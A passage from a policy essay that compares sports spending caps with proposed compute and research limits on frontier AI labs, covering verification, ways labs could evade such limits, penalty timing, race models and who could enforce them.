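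The compute cap might itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes may explain most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Both help more as training runs get larger. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16. If future improvements also depend on scale, labs confined to small runs will gain less from them.

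This would make a cap more durable, but the evidence is limited. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolated the trend to 10^23. Ho thinks that better training data accounts for much of the recent progress, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Part of that progress comes from training new models on the output of stronger ones. A halt would stop labs from building stronger models, but they could still train new models on the output of existing ones.

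### Checking what researchers do

Because a compute cap alone would not last, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses such as drug discovery.

A ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on large runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s, and the draft lets anyone own twice that many without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need big clusters to find out which ones work at scale. Under the draft, inspectors would read the code of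 every monitored run and look for methods that are not on the approved list.

Scher lists 28 ways to check on researchers. Whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are ready to use. An American programme for reporting financial fraud, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared companies, Scher favours software that reads the code and reports only possible violations, so that inspectors don't see trade secrets. The software would have to be hard to fool, and inspectors would need proof that the company had shown it everything.

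There are fairly few people to watch, since Scher roughly estimates that thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance the most capable models. Scher also guesses that making the work a crime would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and nearly all investors obey the law. If progress fell in proportion, an improvement of 10 times a year would shrink to about 1.3 times at most, and the 10^24 limit could last for 20 years or more. But progress might fall by less, because a few good ideas can account for much of it.

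AI systems that do research would change this calculation, because a secret project could then rely on chips and need few people who might talk. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. By September 2026 Amodei was naming AI's help in building new models as the main reason for faster progress. Inspectors would therefore have to watch how people use models as well as how labs train them. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for any restriction on research.

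### Is the chance to impose limits shrinking?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. Four, such as the political influence of AI companies, are reversible. Six, including the spread of chips to many small owners, would be difficult to reverse. The other five, including better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, are almost impossible to reverse.

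Once a dangerous model has been trained, a limit on training would come too late, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a lab makes many copies during training. Governments would then have to monitor very small clusters of chips, because a lab might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it.

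Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends acting early with measures that cost little. Governments could keep records of who owns AI chips, fund research into monitoring, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chip-making equipment away from countries that would refuse inspections. Waiting may be especially risky if progress speeds up. In the illustrative model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, AI needs about 15 months to get halfway to a system that outperforms the top human experts, and only three more to finish. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to declare their chips, which is longer than those last three months.

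The argument for modest early steps is sound even for someone who doubts that a halt will ever be necessary, because a government that knows where the chips are can still decide not to restrict them. But Barnett's measures mostly protect control over hardware. They would do little to slow improvements in algorithms, so the option to halt would keep losing value even if governments adopted all of them. MIRI staff wrote this paper, the draft treaty and the study of research restrictions, so agreement among the three adds little support.

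### Costs, lost benefits and abuse of power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI, cost industry and investors a lot of money, and end the American lead. It could also expose secrets to foreign inspectors. People would keep today's models, and the technical body could exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Nobody can say what the forgone models would have been worth, but the loss would grow each year, and the halt might last decades.

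The blog post on gigawatts is more optimistic about the costs. It argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so a joint slowdown would let the labs' revenue catch up with their spending. It also expects a slowdown to make the stock market fall, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every AI company would gain. Investors have paid for continued rapid growth, and they would lose money even if the labs saved some. The post replies that the fall would be worse if it came later, after companies had borrowed more.

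The potential for abuse is a more serious objection. The treaty would gather nearly all AI chips in places that governments can inspect and shut down. Officials would interview researchers and monitor where they work, and Scher's list of possible checks includes lie detectors, sting operations and software that records what employees do on their computers. Scher warns that bad actors could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

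Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because a private company that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could give unmatched power to ten people or fewer. That is a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but for anyone who thinks it distant or unlikely, the treaty would impose certain surveillance to prevent a remote danger. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty, so much of the dispute depends on how likely extinction is and how much a halt would reduce the risk.

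The draft also gives the American and Chinese governments a great deal of control over everyone else. Any run larger than 10^22 FLOP in any member country would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A run of that size takes 16 chips about a week, which is within reach of a university department. Lasting changes to the limits would also need both governments' agreement, so either could keep the halt in place after the other had decided that the danger was over.

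## What transfers from the sports cases to limits on AI labs

Like a spending cap in sport, a limit on AI labs needs something inspectors can measure, a penalty larger than the gain from cheating, members with no better option outside the agreement, and a design that suits its purpose. Sports leagues have experience with all four, but in some respects the labs' position is so different that copying a sports rule would do harm.

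### Measuring what a lab spends

Football's regulators mostly look for owners who pay their club too much, as the commission found at Manchester City. Under a spending cap on AI labs, the worry would be investors who charge a lab too little. Several of the labs' biggest investors also rent computers to them and could undercharge them.

Anthropic's ties are the best documented, because it filed for a public share sale in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion as they deliver capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describe other agreements between Anthropic and some of these suppliers.

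| Supplier | Anthropic pays | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | Option to buy $10bn of shares; can tie $30bn of funding to revenue targets; sells rival models |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn by April 2036 | Has invested $18bn; may own up to 12% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | Agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5bn |
| Broadcom | Rent on chips | $42bn of notes cover the rent, at 9% interest |
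| SpaceXAI | Up to $15bn a year | Sells rival models |

The SpaceXAI figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which adds that Anthropic may be paying a large premium. OpenAI has similar ties. In October 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which then held about 27% of OpenAI's shares.

These figures are totals, not prices per chip, so they don't show whether any supplier gives a lab a special price. A regulator would have to find out, and UEFA's old test of whether the owner controlled or strongly influenced a company would not have helped. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly "strategic business partners", while a company belonging to the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A regulator who looked only for control would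 conclude that the suppliers are unconnected. It would do better to copy UEFA's present practice of checking any sponsor's price, linked or not.

Suppose a lab has a spending cap of $10 billion a year and reports spending $9 billion, including $4 billion on cloud computing that it bought from a shareholder at half the market price.

| Larkfield, $ billion | In its accounts | At fair market value |
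|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing from the shareholder | 4 | 8 |
| Everything else | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **9** | **13** |
| Compared with the cap | 1 under | 3 over |

The shareholder has in effect given Larkfield $4 billion of computing. Formula One's rule for sister companies would cover this, because the FIA counts whichever is higher, the price paid or the fair value.

A half-price deal is easy to spot, but a smaller discount could be enough. At 20% off, the same $4 billion buys $5 billion of computing, which puts Larkfield exactly on the cap and hides $1 billion of it. Cloud companies routinely give large customers discounts, so an expert could defend this one as ordinary. Market prices also change, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If Larkfield had signed at the full market price just before the rise, its contract would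 look 23% below market a few months later. So the regulator would have to value each contract at market prices on the day the parties signed it.

Larkfield could also pay later. Interest on Broadcom's notes compounds instead of being paid in cash. If Larkfield moved $4 billion of rent into notes on those terms, a cap on cash payments would not count any of it, and after five years the lab would owe about $6.2 billion. Chelsea's long player contracts similarly moved costs into later years. The remedy is to charge the computing to the year in which the lab uses it.

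A cap on total spending would also conflict with contracts that labs have already signed. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon alone average more than $11 billion a year until April 2036. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A cap that forced Anthropic to turn customers away would cut its income without reducing those payments. Spanish clubs over their limit have had the same trouble with players' contracts, and La Liga gives them years to get back under it.

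### Counting compute instead of dollars

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring how labs use their chips, without relying on prices. Each lab would log every job on its chips, convert the hours of different chips into one unit, and publish, perhaps every two weeks, the shares used for research that makes models more capable and for everything else. An outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, the share going to capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. A lab under such a limit could keep its cloud contracts and use the capacity for something else.

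The closest parallel in sport to a limit on the computing AI labs use for capabilities research is Formula One's limit on wind tunnels and simulations, and the same kinds of cheating are likely. Dean and Larsen worry most about labs that use outside computing or label capabilities research as something else, and they note that labs can do both without an outright lie. The FIA now counts the whole salary of an engineer who splits the year between a yacht and the race car. Dean and Larsen would similarly count any research that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. That is hard on honest safety researchers, but a looser definition would encourage labs to relabel capabilities research as safety work.

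By one estimate, good auditing could hold the measurement error to about 6%, even when labs try to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a lab's total compute, a lab limited to 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% above its limit.

Growth in computing power is a bigger weakness. In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of a lab's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in ability once AI systems do the research on AI. Rough arithmetic gives a similar figure. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. A lab that uses 64 of its 100 units of compute for capabilities would drop to 15 under the cap. At that growth rate, it would have 400 units a year later and could use 60 for capabilities, almost as many as before the cap. UEFA's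 squad-cost rule works the same way, letting wages rise with income. A fixed limit, like Formula One's, would hold for longer, but the labs would fight it harder because each year it would take away a larger share of the compute they could otherwise use.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on what goes into AI research, even one that never mentions compute, needs verified accounts of how labs use their compute. Without them, a lab could do the forbidden work on machines that nobody is monitoring.

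An auditor of an AI lab may be unable to share its evidence with the lab's rivals, a problem that football hardly has. Rivals can read Everton's accounts and learn little that helps them win matches. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually wide access, but Anthropic could remove anything from the report that was not already public. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but OpenAI or Google would then have to take METR's word for what it saw, and METR adds that much of the evidence had more than one plausible reading.

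### Penalties that arrive too late

The Premier League announced the commission's decision on Manchester City 93 months after opening its investigation, and the club still has no penalty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. IFP, a Washington think tank, uses an older estimate of about seven months.

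| Delay | Months | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Dean and Larsen's proposed reports | 0.5 | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| Premier League limit from charge to end of hearing | 2.8 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| FIA's review of the 2025 accounts | 8 | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Nottingham Forest, end of period to deduction | 9 | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
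| Everton's first case, end of period to deduction | 17 | 26 times | 5.4 times |
| Manchester City, investigation to decision | 93 | 60 million times | 10,000 times |

The last row shows only how different the two timescales are, and is not a forecast. The best public models now manage tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours. Multiplied by 60 million, that becomes hundreds of thousands of years of work, and no trend of this kind can run for 93 months.

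The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's rerun of the analysis, found that it changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, although the task lengths could be out by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, these tasks may not resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths forecast from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If Naam is right, a slow tribunal matters less than the first column of growth figures suggests. Even so, on the seven-month estimate, by the end of a case as slow as Everton's, models would be handling tasks five times as long as at the time of the breach.

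A late penalty can still hurt a football club because the club will want to win next season too, but an AI lab may not get another chance to compete. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The probability that the AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, which also runs from 0 to 1.

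Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5, so each team values a safe win by its rival half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the rival can overtake only by going below 0.2, which would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the rival stays behind. If the leader chose 0.5, the rival could overtake at just under 0.3, which beats the 0.25 it would get by losing. The leader therefore settles at 0.4, its lead divided by the enmity, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

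Now suppose two equally capable teams promise each other full safety. Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.75. A team that secretly lowers its safety to 0.99 is certain to win and has an expected payoff of 0.99, a gain of 0.24. The model has no penalties, but suppose we add a tribunal that always catches the cheating team but decides before the race ends only one time in ten. The penalty would then have to be at least 2.4 to deter cheating, which is more than twice the value of winning. A penalty after the race has no effect if there has been a disaster, and if the cheating team won safely, it may be too powerful to punish.

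A lead may not be decisive. In Gan's model, a year's head start only improves a lab's odds. If leads fade, a later fine or ban keeps some of its force. But a regulator cannot know in advance whether a lead will be decisive, so relying on late penalties is risky.

Formula One has a better kind of penalty. When the FIA cut Red Bull's testing, it took away part of what the team needed for its next car. A lab over its limit could lose research compute in the next two-week period. A deployment lag would instead make cheating less useful, by letting labs use only models of at least a certain age, say six months, in their own research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on research compute as similar to a lag or slightly better. Politics aside, they would use both, the cap for its immediate effect and the lag for the long run.

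Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model also gives a reason not to copy sport too closely. In the model, the leading team takes fewer safety precautions as its lead shrinks, and two equal teams in open competition take none. Formula One gives its weakest teams the most testing in order to close the gaps. Doing the same for AI labs, without a safety rule that everyone keeps, would make the race more dangerous. Risk in the model also rises as teams learn more about each other's capability, which counts against publishing compute accounts. I think this objection is weak, because the model's teams cannot make agreements, and labs would publish their accounts to support agreements.

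### Who could expel a lab

UEFA and the FIA can punish clubs and teams because they control the competition those clubs and teams most want to win. Nobody controls access to AI customers in that way, but a few companies and governments control something the labs need.

There are so few chip makers that they could in principle refuse to supply a lab that broke its limit. But chips they have already sold keep working, and Barnett considers existing chips much harder to track than new ones. Chip makers also earn more when labs buy more, so they have a financial reason not to enforce a limit.

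Cloud companies have a stronger hold over the labs, and they come closer than anyone else in the industry to a league's position. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, so a cloud company could cut them off quickly. EconoTimes reports that cloud companies' marketplaces also brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts that revenue at $16.3 billion, so nearly $8 billion came through the same kind of company that supplies the chips.

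Cloud providers have conflicting motives for enforcing a cap. If Amazon expelled Anthropic, it would put at risk $110 billion of future payments and the value of its own $18 billion investment. UEFA has been reluctant to exclude famous clubs even when much smaller sums were at stake. Google, by contrast, sells rival models and might gain from expelling a competitor. And Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly run their own data centres, so no outside provider could cut them off.

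Only governments could bind every lab in a country and shield the arrangement from antitrust law, but they would need far more staff and money than they have. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body. By Zinner's account, Anthropic's compute costs were 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $9 billion. At that rate, Anthropic spends $84 million on compute in less than two days.

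Governments can also break the rules. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. The dispute over Manchester City's sponsorship was partly about whether the money came from a government, but the commission could order the club to hand over documents. Nobody could order a government to do that if it were secretly supplying its national lab with chips.

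An American limit would not cover Chinese labs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This is plausible while Chinese labs are behind, but it would stop being true once they caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take about six months if American labs stopped completely. It would take longer if American labs only slowed down. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, uses game theory to explain why slowing unilaterally fails, and looks for ways the two countries could check on each other.

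IFP wants the United States to prepare such checks in its talks with China. It also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, to preserve the American lead. Trying to preserve that lead makes the checks harder to agree on, since China has little reason to accept inspections that would keep it in second place. Smaller football clubs similarly complained that UEFA's limits would keep them behind.

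Limits on AI labs would also have to deal with new entrants. The FIA decides who may join Formula One, but anyone with enough money can start an AI lab, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model extra teams can make a disaster more likely. A limit that covered only today's labs would encourage their engineers to leave and found new ones. An investor could also get around a limit by putting $10 billion into each of three labs and letting them share results. To prevent that, a regulator would have to count linked labs together, as UEFA looks at transfers between linked clubs. Google already owns one leading lab and has an option on shares in another, Anthropic, and it is not obvious how much of Anthropic's compute should count towards Google's limit.

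### What the limit would be for

UEFA wrote its rules to keep clubs solvent. A league would still have a winner if every club halved its wage bill, but halving every lab's compute would delay any benefits and harms from the next models. A league can set its cap at a level that keeps the competition close and the clubs in business. Setting a cap for AI labs requires estimating how much good and how much harm faster development would do, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

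IFP proposes a conditional limit because a slowdown could delay benefits such as economic growth and new cures. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A lab that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move people and compute to safety research or to new uses of existing models. Sports caps, by contrast, apply every season regardless of circumstances. A conditional rule would delay fewer benefits if the danger never comes, but somebody has to judge whether a lab has crossed a threshold, and the lab will have a strong interest in the answer.

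Nearly all of a football club's spending goes into competing with other clubs, while much of an AI lab's spending goes into serving customers. Those customers gain nothing from a cap that makes the service slower or more expensive, which is another reason to limit research compute rather than total spending.

The effect of a limit on the leading labs also depends on their share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used 20% to 30%. With the AI labs of Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, partly because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips.

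About 16 million H100 equivalents were running at that time, so a limit on the five labs would have missed at least 8 million. By the arithmetic used for the draft treaties, 100,000 of the missed H100 equivalents, little more than 1%, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. Most of the missed chips do other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media. Their owners may lack the researchers to train a leading model, but they could rent the chips to someone who has those researchers.

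Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing power and keep expanding a third faster than the world as a whole, they will have about 80% within five years. A limit on those two labs would then cover most of the total. But a limit on how much they may hold would prevent this growth, and the chips they did not buy would go to others, probably at lower prices. Formula One did not have this problem, because someone outside the sport cannot use a wind tunnel to win a race.

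### Is football the wrong comparison?

A critic could accept all of this and still conclude that sport is a bad guide. No sports body has tried to slow a technology down. European clubs' total costs doubled while UEFA's limits were in force, and nobody at UEFA considered that a failure. The limits that worked best, in Spain and in Formula One, worked because the organiser decides who may compete. AI has no such organiser, its race may happen only once, and most of the people at risk are not in it. Nuclear arms control looks like a closer comparison on every count. There is also a practical danger. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to pace AI before long, complains that no one knows what that would involve, and fears that policymakers will then adopt a flawed version. They might choose a spending cap because it is familiar and easy to explain.

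The critic is right that the rules themselves would suit AI badly, whether a cap on total spending, a limit tied to income or a scale that helps the stragglers. But sport is still useful as evidence of how rich organisations behave under a limit. Nuclear treaties bind governments, so they offer little evidence about a company whose shareholder is also its supplier, or whose lawyers can spend years contesting an investigation. Clubs did these things to win league titles, and labs, which have much more to gain, should be expected to do them at least as much.

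One reason to hope that labs would behave better than football clubs is that many of their own staff fear the technology, as the July statement showed, and some would surely report a lab that was hiding its compute. Few people in football have a comparable motive, and the Manchester City case began only after a leak.
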